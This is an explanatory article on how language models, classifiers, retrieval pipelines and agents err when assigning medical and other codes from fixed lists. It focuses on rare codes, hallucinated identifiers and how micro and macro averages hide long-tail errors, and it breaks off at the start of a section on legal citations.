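# Rare-code errors when language models assign free text to fixed code lists

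## Fixed code lists, long tails and how errors are counted

A code list is a fixed, officially maintained set of permitted entries, each with an identifier and a description. Hospitals use code lists to bill for treatment, customs offices to set duties, and statistics agencies to count jobs and businesses. In each case, someone has to read free text and pick the entry that fits it. Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, now do part of this work. Their error rate is highest on rare entries. The wrong answer is often a real entry, correctly formatted and close in meaning to the right one, so a reader who sees only the answer has no reason to doubt it.

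Medical coding is the most studied case. *Model selection meets clinical semantics* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes part of a de-identified discharge summary from Taiwan. A woman fell and hurt her right wrist, and her discharge diagnosis begins "Right distal radius fracture - post open reduction and internal fixation". This means she broke the lower end of the radius, the forearm bone on the thumb side, and surgeons realigned the pieces and fixed them in place. Taiwanese hospitals use ICD-10-CM, the American edition of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Its code for this fracture is S52.501A.

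| Characters | Meaning in S52.501A | A neighbouring value |
|---|---|---|
| S52 | fracture of the forearm | S62: fracture at wrist and hand level |
| 5 (fourth) | lower end of the radius | 1: upper end of the radius |
| 0 (fifth) | kind of fracture not specified | 1: fracture of the radial styloid, the bony tip at the wrist |
| 1 (sixth) | right arm | 9: side not specified |
| A (seventh) | initial encounter, closed fracture | P: later encounter, closed fracture that healed out of position |

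Two US agencies maintain the list: the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the large public health insurance programmes, and the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS). CMS publishes a description for every full code. Under CMS and NCHS's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), the first three characters form a category and each further character narrows it. Coders may report only full-length codes, so S52.501, which lacks its final letter, is invalid.

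Some of the code comes from coding rules rather than the discharge summary. The printed extract does not mention whether the bone broke the skin, so coders use a default. According to the orthopedic notes of the US insurer MVP Health Care, a fracture not designated as open or closed counts as closed. The fifth character also follows a rule. CMS and NCHS reserve "unspecified" codes for records with too little information to support a more specific code, and "other" codes for records whose detail has no code of its own. Most lists need leftover entries like these, but a system can misuse them for almost any record and still return a valid code.

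The fall has its own code, W19.XXXA, in which three placeholder X's put the A in the seventh position. In the United States, such external-cause codes are voluntary unless a state or payer requires them.

Other fields also use fixed lists. Customs offices classify goods by the Harmonized System. Nearly all trading countries share its six-digit codes, and each country adds its own digits to form the tariff code that determines the duty. Statistics agencies turn a survey answer such as "I look after the machines at a dairy" into an occupation code, and the dairy into an industry code. These lists are short compared with medical ones; the international occupation list, ISCO-08, for example, has 436 groups at its finest level. Product numbers identify the articles that a shop or manufacturer sells, often with no hierarchy, and they change whenever the catalogue does. A case citation such as 347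 U.S. 483 gives the volume, the series and the first page of a court decision, here *Brown v. Board of Education*. No single office keeps a list of all citations, but each is still right or wrong, depending on whether it leads to the decision. Species names have two parts, genus and species, and taxonomists revise the accepted names as they regroup organisms.

### The long tail

The 2027 edition of ICD-10-CM, in force since October 2026, has more than 74,000 codes, according to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*. Much of that number comes from multiplying the options within a single diagnosis. For example, an unspecified fracture of the lower radius, which most patients would call a broken wrist, can be coded as right, left or side not stated, and each of these takes one of sixteen final letters, for a total of 48 codes.

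Coders use only a few of the codes often. Much of the evidence comes from MIMIC-IV, a research collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. In *Mimic-IV-ICD*, Nguyen, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) counted 122,317 hospital stays with ICD-10 codes, averaging 16.1 codes per stay. They found 26,096 distinct diagnosis and procedure codes, half of which appear on three or fewer discharge summaries. At no more than three summaries each, those 13,048 codes account for at most about 39,000 of the nearly two million code assignments, or 2%.

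Other counts of the same collection agree. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Probability-Biased Attention over Directed Bipartite Graphs for Long-Tail ICD Coding*, report that over 70% of codes occur fewer than ten times. Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman (2026), in *CoLa-ICD*, found that of 25,945 codes, 19,532 occurred between one and ten times in the training data and only 480 occurred more than 500 times. A distribution like this, with a few very frequent entries and a great many rare ones, is called a long tail.

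Many patients have at least one of the less frequent codes. Gan, Rybinski and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows*, examined MIMIC-III, an older collection that uses the previous edition of the classification, ICD-9. The 50 most frequent codes made up 33.92% of all assignments, but no hospital stay had all its codes among those 50. Even the 800 most frequent codes fully covered only 20.48% of stays, so roughly four stays in five needed at least one code outside those 800.

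Researchers use very different cut-offs for "rare" codes. *TransICD* (Biswas, 2021) calls the MIMIC-III distribution extremely long-tailed because 87.5% of its codes appear on fewer than 100 summaries, while only 1.84% of diagnosis codes appear on more than 1,000. Cheng and colleagues' lowest band stops at ten occurrences. *ShifaMind* (2026) starts from the 50 most frequent codes in MIMIC-IV and labels the last 18 of them the tail, though even the rarest of those has 9,435 admissions. A good score on that tail is no evidence about codes with three examples, so a claim about rare codes means little unless it specifies the dataset and the cut-off.

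A code can be rare in one body of data and common in another. V97.33XD, for a follow-up visit after being sucked into a jet engine, is a long-running internet joke, so it may well appear many times in a language model's training text, though hardly any hospital has used it. Frequencies also differ between institutions. Z51.11, for a chemotherapy visit, recurs constantly in the records of the Taiwanese hospital that Dai and colleagues studied but would scarcely appear at an eye clinic. How often a code is recorded can also differ from how often the event happens. Falls are one of the most common causes of injury, but W19.XXXA, for an unspecified fall, can be scarce in the records of a hospital that isn't required to report it.

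Researchers usually measure only how often a code appears in hospital records. Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, grouped codes by their frequency in MIMIC-IV and acknowledged that frequency in a language model's training text, which they did not measure, may differ. For a language model that never trained on hospital records, "rare" in most published results is therefore a proxy for how rarely a code appears in the model's training text, which nobody has measured.

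### Four ways to assign a code

A language model can write a code such as "S52.501A" from memory, producing it a few characters at a time like any other string. Nothing in this process checks the result against the list. Accuracy depends on how often the code and its description appeared together in the training text.

A trained classifier learns from past records and the codes people assigned to them. For each new text, it computes a score between 0 and 1 for every code it has learned, then returns the codes whose scores exceed a threshold. PLM-ICD, a standard system for hospital coding, works this way. A classifier cannot return an invalid code unless the list has changed since training, but it needs examples of each code. In the MIMIC-IV split that Nguyen and colleagues proposed, 866 of the 26,096 codes never occur in the training portion, so a classifier that learns only from examples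 cannot learn them.

In retrieval followed by choice, a search step compares the text with the index or the descriptions in the code list and returns a set of candidates. A language model then picks from them. A code's past frequency matters less here, because rare codes have descriptions just as common ones do. But if the search fails to return the right code, the model cannot choose it.

An agent is a language model that runs its own lookups, with each step depending on what the previous one returned. Yock and colleagues built one with nine tools, which let the model search the alphabetical index, browse the codes beneath a heading, read the full entry for a candidate and consult the official guidelines. The submission tool accepts only codes that an earlier search or browse returned. CMS and NCHS prescribe a similar procedure for people, who must find a term in the index and then verify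 the code in the full list.

### Kinds of error

For the broken wrist, S52.501Z and S52.501 are both invalid codes, the first because Z is not a permitted ending and the second because it is truncated. A simple lookup catches both errors. People also assign invalid codes, and Dai and colleagues had to discard hospital summaries whose codes were invalid.

A valid but wrong code passes the lookup. S52.502A puts the fracture in the left arm. S52.101A, which CMS lists for the upper end of the right radius, differs from the correct code by one character but puts the fracture at the elbow. S52.531A specifies a Colles' fracture, a common type of break at the lower end of the radius, which the woman may have had but nobody recorded. These three codes are all in category S52, but other wrong answers are further from the correct code. S62.011A is for a break in the scaphoid, a small bone of the right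 wrist (AAPC's *ICD 10 Coding Alert* works through a case in which it is correct). M80.031A, a right forearm fracture due to age-related osteoporosis, is in a different chapter, yet it is a very believable answer for an older woman who fell. An error's distance from the correct code in the hierarchy is a poor guide to how convincing it looks or how much harm it does.

In *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, Yuan, Strong and colleagues (2025) tested a range of models on outpatient notes that two experts had coded independently. A typical near miss was I11.0 (hypertensive heart disease with heart failure) in place of I11.9 (the same disease without heart failure). When the researchers accepted any answer that agreed with the reference up to two levels above the full code, the best model's score rose from 43.0 to 53.8 out of 100. They fairly describe near misses as a substantial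 portion of the failures, but about four fifths of the gap to 100 remained.

Classifiers show much the same pattern. Gan and colleagues compared PLM-ICD's output on MIMIC-IV with the reference codes. Of all the codes in either set, 42% appeared in both. This rose to 51% when only the first three characters had to match.

An answer can also be too general. S52.509A is accurate but does not specify the side. The record does, and CMS and NCHS require the highest level of detail that the record supports. Exact-match scoring counts this code as an error, just as it would a code for the wrong arm. The word "unspecified" does not by itself indicate an error, since the description of the correct code for this patient also contains it.

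Omitted codes are harder to notice. If a system returns S52.501A and leaves out the fall, everything in its output is right.

The most important error for the long tail is the missed rare item, a text whose true code is rare but which received another code, usually a common one. Nothing then appears under the rare code to prompt a check, and the common code gains one more item among thousands. Answers are judged against reference codes assigned by human coders, which can also be wrong. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard*, found signs that coders had under-assigned some frequent MIMIC-III codes by up to 35%.

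### Precision, recall and the two averages

Scoring starts from three counts for each code. True positives (TP) are items that received the code and should have. False positives (FP) received it and should not have, and false negatives (FN) should have received it and did not. From these follow:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the code's uses that were right;
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the code's true items that the system found;
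- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low.

Micro and macro averages both summarize results for thousands of codes in one number, but they weight the codes differently. A micro average adds up the counts over all codes and computes the score once, so common codes dominate it. A macro average computes the score for each code and then takes the unweighted mean, so a code with two items counts as much as a code with two thousand.

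An invented workload shows the difference. It has 10,000 items, each with exactly one true code, and the system gives each item one answer. Of the 200 codes, 100 are common, with 98 items each, and 100 are rare, with two items each.

| Invented workload | Codes | Items | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common codes | 100 | 9,800 | 9,310 | 490 | 95% |
| Rare codes | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
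| All items pooled | 200 | 10,000 | 9,410 | 590 | 94.1% |
| Average over codes | 200 | – | – | – | 72.5% |

If each item gets one answer and every wrong answer is a valid code, each error is a false positive for one code and a false negative for another. Micro precision, micro recall and micro F1 then all equal the overall accuracy of 94.1%. Macro recall is 72.5%, halfway between 95% and 50%, because the two groups contain the same number of codes. If the system got every rare item wrong, overall accuracy would fall only to 93.1%, a change many managers would attribute to noise, but macro recall would fall to 47.5%.

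Precision depends on which codes the misclassified items receive, and the table doesn't show this. Suppose first that all 100 missed rare items receive common codes and that no common item receives a rare one. Precision on the rare codes is then 100%, although the system finds only half of their items. Precision on the common codes, taken together, is 9,310 out of 9,900, or 94.0%. Without the misclassified rare items it would have been 95.0%, so someone auditing the common codes would barely notice them.

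Suppose instead that 100 of the 490 miscoded common items are assigned rare codes. They make up about 1% of the common items, but they equal the number of rare items coded correctly, so precision on the rare codes falls to 50%.

Real gaps between the micro and macro averages are much wider than the one in the invented example. Nguyen and colleagues tested a classifier called LAAT on the 50 most frequent ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV, where it scored a micro F1 of 72.6 and a macro F1 of 68.2 out of 100. On the full set of codes, its micro F1 was 55.4 and its macro F1 was 4.5. Three years later, CoLa-ICD, a classifier designed with rare codes in mind, scored a micro F1 of 60.0 and a macro F1 of 10.8 on the full set.

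Macro averages can also mislead, because they rest on very little data per code. In the invented workload, the recall of a rare code can only be 0, 50 or 100%. In Nguyen and colleagues' split of MIMIC-IV, the test set has 7,851 summaries and 9,159 distinct codes, so one lucky or unlucky answer can move a code's score across the full scale. Cheng and colleagues advise caution in interpreting their macro F1 for similar reasons.

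A compromise is to pool the counts within frequency bands. Yock and colleagues did this on 150 MIMIC-IV summaries. They counted each false negative in the band of the reference code and each false positive in the band of the code the system returned. If a system returns a common code in place of a rare one, the error therefore lowers recall in the rare band and precision in the common band. Their results cover all four ways of assigning codes. Three of the four systems below use the same language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

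| Method | System | Micro F1, rare codes (0–100 training occurrences) | Micro F1, common codes (over 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Claude Opus 4.6 without tools | 0.182 | 0.498 |
| Classifier | PLM-ICD | 0.227 | 0.656 |
| Retrieval, then choice | CodeSeeker with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.607 |
| Agent | Claude Opus 4.6 with nine tools | 0.354 | 0.577 |

Every system does worse on rare codes, but the size of the drop varies widely. The classifier scores highest on common codes but loses about two thirds of its score on rare ones, while CodeSeeker, a fixed sequence of search and selection steps, loses less than a tenth. With 150 summaries, the smaller differences are uncertain, but the gap between CodeSeeker and the other systems on rare codes is too large to be due to chance. That gap does not extend to every kind of code. Yock and colleagues scored a second set of 153 summaries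 on injury and external-cause codes, like those for the broken wrist and the fall, and CodeSeeker's F1 with the same model was 0.010 for rare codes and 0.013 for common ones.

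## Codes recalled from memory

A language model that assigns codes from memory can use only what it learned from its training text. Yock and colleagues compared four methods, and this one scored lowest on both rare and common codes. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) identifies the recall of rare codes as the key bottleneck for models that write codes out. Such a model has to produce every code itself, so it can omit a rare one even when the note contains the evidence for it.

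### Storing an arbitrary string

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short chunks of characters. To write a code, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and repeats. It must always pick some token, and after "S52." the probable ones look like the rest of a code. A model that has not learned the right ending well will therefore usually write a wrong one in the right format.

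A model can often fill gaps in its memory with related knowledge, but it can rarely work out an identifier this way. The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a list of signs and symptoms used to describe rare diseases, gives ataxia (poor coordination of movement) the identifier HP:0001251 and tremor HP:0001337. Nothing about ataxia implies the digits 1251. A model trained on thousands of articles about ataxia may define it correctly, but it can reproduce the identifier only if the term and the identifier occurred together in the training text.

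ICD-10-CM codes are only partly arbitrary. No rule leads from "fracture of the forearm" to S52, but in the codes for a broken wrist, a sixth character of 1 means the right arm and 2 means the left. In principle, a model that has learned S52.501A and this pattern could produce S52.502A even if that code never appeared in its training data. The opening characters also appear far more often than any full code, because every forearm fracture code starts with S52. We should therefore expect recall to be best at the start of a code and worst at the end.

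Tokenization makes the pattern harder to learn. GPT-4 groups digits in threes, so it splits S52.501A into "S", "52", a full stop, "501" and "A". The token 501 combines three fields: the lower end of the bone, the unspecified kind of fracture and the right arm. The left arm has a different token, 502, and the model has to learn from examples that the two differ only in which arm they specify.

### A test on 27,000 billing codes

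In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) tested models' recall of every code that the Mount Sinai Health System had recorded in a year. The set contained 7,697 codes from ICD-9-CM, 15,950 from ICD-10-CM and 3,673 from CPT, the American list of procedure codes. The researchers gave each model a code's standard description and asked for the code. This is easier than coding a discharge summary because the description needs no interpretation.

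GPT-4 did best, exactly matching 45.9% of the ICD-9-CM codes, 33.9% of the ICD-10-CM codes and 49.8% of the CPT codes. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, matched fewer than 3% of the codes on each list. The team ran these tests in December 2023, so the scores are outdated, but the pattern of errors is still informative.

In the same paper, the researchers also drew a random sample of 200 ICD-10-CM codes, with each code's chance of selection proportional to how often it is used. Two physicians judged how close the inexact answers were in meaning. GPT-4's answer was exact or equivalent for 78.0% of this sample. Almost all of the 44-point gap between 33.9% and 78.0% comes from the weighting. GPT-4 matched 75.5% of the weighted sample exactly, which accounts for 41.6 points. Accepting equivalent codes added the other 2.5 points, or five codes.

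The 33.9% exact-match figure is roughly a macro average, with every code counted once. The median code on that list was used nine times in the year. The 75.5% figure is roughly a micro average, because it approximates the share of everyday uses that GPT-4 would get right. The median code in that sample was used 1,735 times.

The looser measure might raise the score more on the full list, where more answers are wrong. Equivalent codes made up about 11% of the wrong answers in the sample, and the same rate on the full list would raise the score there from 33.9% to about 41%. This estimate is rough at best, because it rests on five codes and the two physicians agreed only moderately in their grading.

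Soroush and colleagues also found that 68.8% of GPT-4's errors on ICD-10-CM were codes that CMS accepts on a bill, 12.7% were real headings too general to bill, and 18.5% were codes that did not exist. Out of every 100 codes on the list, GPT-4 therefore got about 34 right, gave a valid but wrong code for 45, and gave an invalid code for 21. Checking the answers against the billing list would have caught fewer than a third of the errors.

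The errors mostly began late in the code, as would be expected given how often opening characters repeat. The longest correct run was three characters in 42% of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM answers and four in 30%, and only 5% had no correct character. Longer codes also had lower match rates, perhaps because each token is another chance to make an error. A model that gets each of five tokens right 90% of the time will get the whole code right only 59% of the time.

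Weaker models often gave the same few wrong answers. GPT-3.5 repeated its wrong ICD-10-CM codes 93.6 times on average, compared with 3.7 times for GPT-4. The most common wrong CPT code for nearly every model was 84120, a urine test for porphyrins, and the researchers found no pattern that explained this.

### Terms in print and identifiers in print

Match rates were higher for codes that the hospital used often, and Soroush and colleagues inferred that these codes also appear more often in training text. *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs* (Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2024) tested this idea more directly. The researchers gave GPT-4 terms from three lists and asked for four kinds of identifier. They also counted how often the identifiers appear in PubMed Central, a large archive of full-text biomedical articles, which they used as a stand-in for the undisclosed training text.

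| Given | Asked for | Items | Mean count of the term | Mean count of the identifier | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign or symptom | HPO identifier | 18,800 | 22,255 | 1 | 8% |
| Part of a cell | Gene Ontology (GO) identifier | 1,839 | 72,887 | 17 | 33% |
| Protein name | Accession number in the protein database UniProtKB | 3,979 | 19,016 | 29 | 46% |
| Protein name | Gene symbol | 3,974 | 19,026 | 11,366 | 95% |

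The two middle percentages come from the paper's counts of correct answers, 599 and 1,830. Its summary table lists 67% and 53% instead, which are close to the percentages of wrong answers.

The terms are common in all four rows, but accuracy rises with the number of times the identifier appears in print. The same holds within each of the first three lists, where accuracy correlated at 0.31 to 0.33 with the identifier's count but only at 0.03 to 0.14 with the term's count. When Do and colleagues ranked the HPO terms by how often their identifiers appear and divided the ranking into twenty equal groups, GPT-4 was accurate only in the top group.

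A follow-up paper, *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025), tested GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on 18,988 HPO terms and 4,023 GO terms for parts of the cell. Both models got about 9% of the HPO identifiers and about 17% of the GO identifiers right. In a separate study by the same group, GPT-4o scored 35.6% on the 1,839 GO terms in the table above. Those terms come from the same branch of GO, but their identifiers appear in print more often on average (17 times, against 9.9 for the larger set). An accuracy figure for a list therefore depends heavily on which entries the researchers chose.

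The models' accuracy differed most between terms that curators had used and terms they had not. Biologists annotate diseases with HPO terms and proteins with GO terms, but 40.4% of the HPO terms and 54.4% of the GO terms have no annotations. The models linked only 0.3% of these HPO terms and 0.4% of these GO terms to the right identifier.

Hier and colleagues then used a regression on nine features of each term to predict whether the model would succeed. Four features measured exposure: how often the term appeared in the literature, how often its identifier did, the number of annotations, and whether there were any. The others described the term's length, the identifier's digits and the term's place in the hierarchy. For HPO, the regression reached an AUC of 0.94 for Llama and 0.95 for GPT-4o. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success receives a higher predicted probability than a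 randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The exposure features were among the strongest predictors, while term length and hierarchy contributed little.

None of the features depends on the model's answer, so a laboratory could use them to decide in advance which terms to keep away from the model. However, the regression is better at ranking terms than at picking out the safe ones. At the usual cut-off, it identified 48% of GPT-4o's successes on HPO, and GPT-4o was right on 82% of the terms marked as safe. The regression's overall accuracy was 95%, but always predicting failure would be 91% accurate because GPT-4o fails so often.

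Surprisingly, both models did better on HPO identifiers that start with 000, about a third of the list, even after the regression controlled for exposure. Hier and colleagues suggest that both models' tokenisers split these seven-digit identifiers into predictable chunks, such as 000, 125 and 1 for ataxia. But the effect was negligible in GO, whose identifiers also have seven digits, so tokenisation cannot be the whole explanation. Another possibility is that low numbers belong to older HPO entries, which have had more time to appear on web pages that journal article counts don't cover.

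### Identifiers that resemble words

Gene symbols did not fit the pattern. GPT-4's accuracy on them stayed above 80% even for the least used. One plausible reason is that even the rarest groups of gene symbols appear more than 100 times on average, which may be enough for a model to learn them. Another is that symbols resemble the names they stand for, as TP53 resembles "tumor protein p53", so a model can partly work them out.

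Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *From Memorization to Generalization*, tried to separate these explanations by fine-tuning a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it further on 200 pairs from each list, with five phrasings of each question and twenty passes through the data, then tested it on those pairs and on thousands of others from the same list.

| Mapping | Trained pairs newly right | Unseen pairs newly right | Unseen pairs newly wrong |
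|---|---|---|---|
| HPO term to identifier | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| GO term to identifier | 77.0% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Protein name to gene symbol | 24.0% | 7.0% | 4.6% |
| Gene symbol to protein name | 48.0% | 13.9% | 6.0% |

The GO row shows rote learning: the model memorised most of the pairs it trained on, but lost more right answers than it gained on the rest of the list. With gene symbols, some of the improvement carried over to unseen pairs, with a modest net gain of 2.4 points when the model had to produce the symbol and 7.9 points when it had to produce the protein name. Pericharla and colleagues also compared the model's internal representations of names and identifiers. A protein's name was slightly closer to its own symbol than to other symbols, while HPO and GO terms were no closer to their own identifiers than to other identifiers.

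The HPO row is harder to explain, because the model failed to memorise even the pairs it had just trained on. The researchers attribute this to prior exposure: fine-tuning strengthens associations that already exist weakly in the model, and most HPO identifiers appear too rarely in print for it to have formed any. That fits the results, but the evidence comes from one small model and 200 pairs per list. They also cite earlier work in which up to 100 passes through the data did improve recall of hard HPO terms, so these terms seem learnable with enough training. Fine-tuning on coded hospital notes is a different task, because it teaches a model to map whole records to codes.

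### From text to code and back

If a model had stored a code and its description as a single fact, it would be able to give either one when prompted with the other. In *Probing the Intrinsic Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Medical Classifications*, Lunardi, Roitero and Della Mea (2026) tested eight open models in both directions on five classifications, using four styles of prompt and no access to a list. The classifications were GO, ICD-10 (the international edition, which has shorter codes than the American one), its successor ICD-11, the disability classification ICF and the drug classification ATC.

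| Classification | Entries | Best result, text to code | Best result, code to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 | 12,542 | 31.9% | 17.0% |
| ATC | 6,799 | 28.0% | 4.5% |
| ICF | 1,374 | 6.3% | 2.9% |
| GO | 42,271 | 5.8% | 3.7% |
| ICD-11 | 30,966 | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

ICF is the shortest of the five lists, and the best score on it was 6.3%, so a short list is evidently no easier to recall than a long one. ICD-11 is the newest, and the models' training data probably contained little text that uses its codes.

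Scores depended on more than model size. Llama 3.1 70B had the best text-to-code score on every list. With the plainest prompt, it recalled 31.9% of the ICD-10 codes, while Qwen2.5 72B, a slightly larger model, recalled 3.1%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen's score to 17.6% and slightly lowered Llama's. A 27-billion-parameter medical version of Google's Gemma never scored above 7.2%.

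Few entries were right in both directions. For ICD-10, Llama 3.1 70B produced the right code from the description 4,007 times and the exact description from the code 2,131 times. It was right both ways on 942 entries, or 7.5% of the list. If the two abilities were unrelated, chance would give about 680.

Strict scoring explains part of the mismatch, because it counts a correct paraphrase of a description as a failure. It cannot explain the 1,189 cases in which the model wrote the official description word for word from the code but failed to write the code from that description. The likely cause is word order in the training text. Language models learn to predict what comes next, and training on "A is B" often leaves a model unable to answer what B is. Articles tend to put an identifier after the term, while official lists print the code first, so the model may learn the two directions from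 different sources. These results suggest that checking a code by asking the model that wrote it for a description would often fail even when the code is correct.

### Which frequency matters

Two studies from 2026 appear to contradict the account based on exposure. Lunardi and colleagues report that how often a code is used in the real world only weakly predicts whether a model can recall it. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested models including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on SNOMED CT, a very large clinical terminology with numeric identifiers. The correlation between a concept's frequency and the rate of hallucinated identifiers was −0.0386. This was statistically significant because there were so many concepts, but frequency accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in hallucination rates.

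Much of the disagreement arises because the studies counted different things. The SNOMED CT researchers estimated frequency by running commercial software over 100,000 discharge summaries and counting the concepts it found. Discharge summaries name conditions such as asthma or ataxia but rarely give their SNOMED CT numbers, so this is a count of terms. Do and colleagues also found almost no relationship between accuracy and the frequency of terms, but they did find one between accuracy and the frequency of identifiers. An ordinary correlation can also understate an effect that is concentrated in the first few repetitions, because it measures how closely the data follow a straight line.

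Soroush and colleagues' result is somewhat at odds with this, since they did find a link with hospital use. Billing codes may be a special case because coders, insurers and software companies write constantly about the ones hospitals bill most. How often hospitals use a code is a reasonable substitute for a model's exposure to it when people publish the codes they use, but not when the identifiers stay inside databases.

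### A lower bound from facts seen once

There is also a mathematical argument that models must invent some facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) bases it on an estimate that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed as codebreakers during the Second World War. Good published the estimate in 1953 in terms of species frequencies. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 sightings, and 100 species appear in the log exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. If many species were seen only once, there are probably many others that the birdwatcher narrowly missed.

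Kalai and Vempala apply this to facts in training text. They consider arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, and assume that each document contains at most one fact and that all the facts are true. If MF is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of documents n, then with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

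Here, a model is calibrated if it produces statements about as often as they occur in the kind of text it trained on. This differs from the calibration of an answer's confidence, which compares confidence with the share of right answers.

MF estimates the share of true statements in new text that the training text did not contain. A calibrated model must therefore give about the same share of its output to statements absent from the training text. Nearly all of that output is false, because the model has no way to distinguish the true statements from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them. If half of the facts appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model will be wrong in about half of its statements of that kind.

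To apply the bound to codes, we can treat each pairing of a description with a code as a possible fact. A list of N codes has N true pairings and N × (N − 1) false ones, so the third term of the bound is 300/(N − 1). This term is a negligible 0.4% for the 74,000 codes of ICD-10-CM, but 22% for the 1,374 entries of ICF. For a list of 200 codes it exceeds 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing.

The bound also requires that the unseen pairings be about equally likely to be true. This holds reasonably well for HPO numbers but fails for a model that has learned that codes for fractures of the lower radius begin with S52.5. Once the options have narrowed to the 48 codes for an unspecified fracture of the lower radius, the term is 300/47, or more than 6, and the bound no longer guarantees anything. The bound therefore applies to a model that has learned nothing about the code. It does not cover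 answers that are wrong only at the end of the code, which made up much of GPT-4's errors.

A more serious difficulty is that official codes probably appear more than once in the training text. Kalai and Vempala make this point about the titles of published articles, which recur in many indexes and reference lists. They therefore see no statistical necessity for models to invent titles, and they suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. ICD-10-CM codes also recur, because CMS publishes the entire list and many websites copy it. If every code appears several times, MF and the bound are both close to zero, yet GPT-4 missed two thirds of the codes. Developers do remove duplicates from training text, which could reduce several copies of the list to one, but outsiders cannot check whether this happened.

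The HPO results also suggest that a few repetitions are not enough. Do and colleagues used identifier counts to pick the 462 terms that GPT-4 was most likely to get right, and it still failed on 43% of them. The bound explains why a calibrated model must make some errors, but models make many more errors on codes than it requires. For most rare codes, too little repetition explains the errors better than a complete lack of it.

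Later work has refined the bound without making it much more useful for prediction. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) notes that Kalai and colleagues generalised the bound in 2025, and tests the relationship empirically. The weights on MF and miscalibration varied so much between models and datasets that the paper claims only a qualitative relationship among hallucination, MF and miscalibration. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the general form of the bound becomes vacuous once the training text is large enough, without an added assumption about how the probabilities of facts are distributed.

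The bound is lower for miscalibrated models, so they can invent less. Kalai and Vempala expect developers to reduce invention through further training that makes models match the statistics of their training text less closely. A model could, for instance, learn to output "I don't know" instead of a code. Recall tests that count only exact matches score that answer zero, the same as a wrong code.

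### Clinical notes and newer models

In daily use, a model works from a clinical note, so it can misread the note as well as misremember the code. HCC Buddy's *In a coding study, AI hit 91.5% on CPT* (2026), an article on a trade site for medical coders, summarises a study from the August 2026 issue of the *Journal of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons*. The researchers took 90 charts from three hand surgeons, 30 for each of three operations, and asked ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4.0 and Gemini for the codes. The models got 91.5% of the CPT procedure codes right but only 23.9% of the ICD-10 diagnosis codes.

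The study covered only three operations, so a model could do well on CPT by remembering a handful of common codes. The diagnosis codes required more detail. Carpal tunnel syndrome, for example, is G56.01 in the right arm, G56.02 in the left, G56.03 in both and G56.00 if the record does not give the side. A wrong or missing side was the most common error. Prompts that stressed the side improved accuracy. HCC Buddy gives the figure only as "40%", without making clear whether accuracy rose to 40% or by 40%. A reminder cannot add a code to a model's memory, so the models could already produce at least some of the codes they got wrong. Carpal tunnel syndrome is also very common, so rarity was not the main problem here.

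*Comparative Accuracy of Large Language Models for CPT Coding Assignments* tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on orthopaedic procedure notes, 28 of which had reference codes from surgeons. Claude had the highest F1, at 65.9%, followed by Gemini at 62.1% and GPT-5.2 at 56.8%. None of the three returned an invalid code. However, the researchers counted a code only if it appeared in at least two of three runs, so any code a model invented in just one run would have been removed before the check.

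If that result holds more widely, a lookup against the list will catch fewer and fewer of the errors models make on CPT, because the remaining errors are valid but incorrect codes and omissions. On SNOMED CT, where identifiers are longer and more obscure, GPT-5.2 still produced nonexistent identifiers, a few of them repeatedly and many only a few times each. These models and Claude Opus 4.6, which Yock and colleagues tested without tools, appear to be the newest with published results on recall.

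## Legal citations and species names

A model has to memorise the digits in a code such as HP:0001251. Case citations and species names are easier to produce because people build them from ordinary words and regular patterns. A model that has read thousands of them can compose a new one that looks normal, even if the case or species does not exist.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) discusses one such citation, *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993).

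| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* | name of the case, usually the two parties |
| 995 | volume |
| F.2d | reporter: the second series of the *Federal Reporter*, which prints decisions of the federal courts of appeals |
| 348 | page where the decision should begin |
| 352–53 | pages with the passage relied on |
| 2d Cir. 1993 | court (the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in New York) and year |

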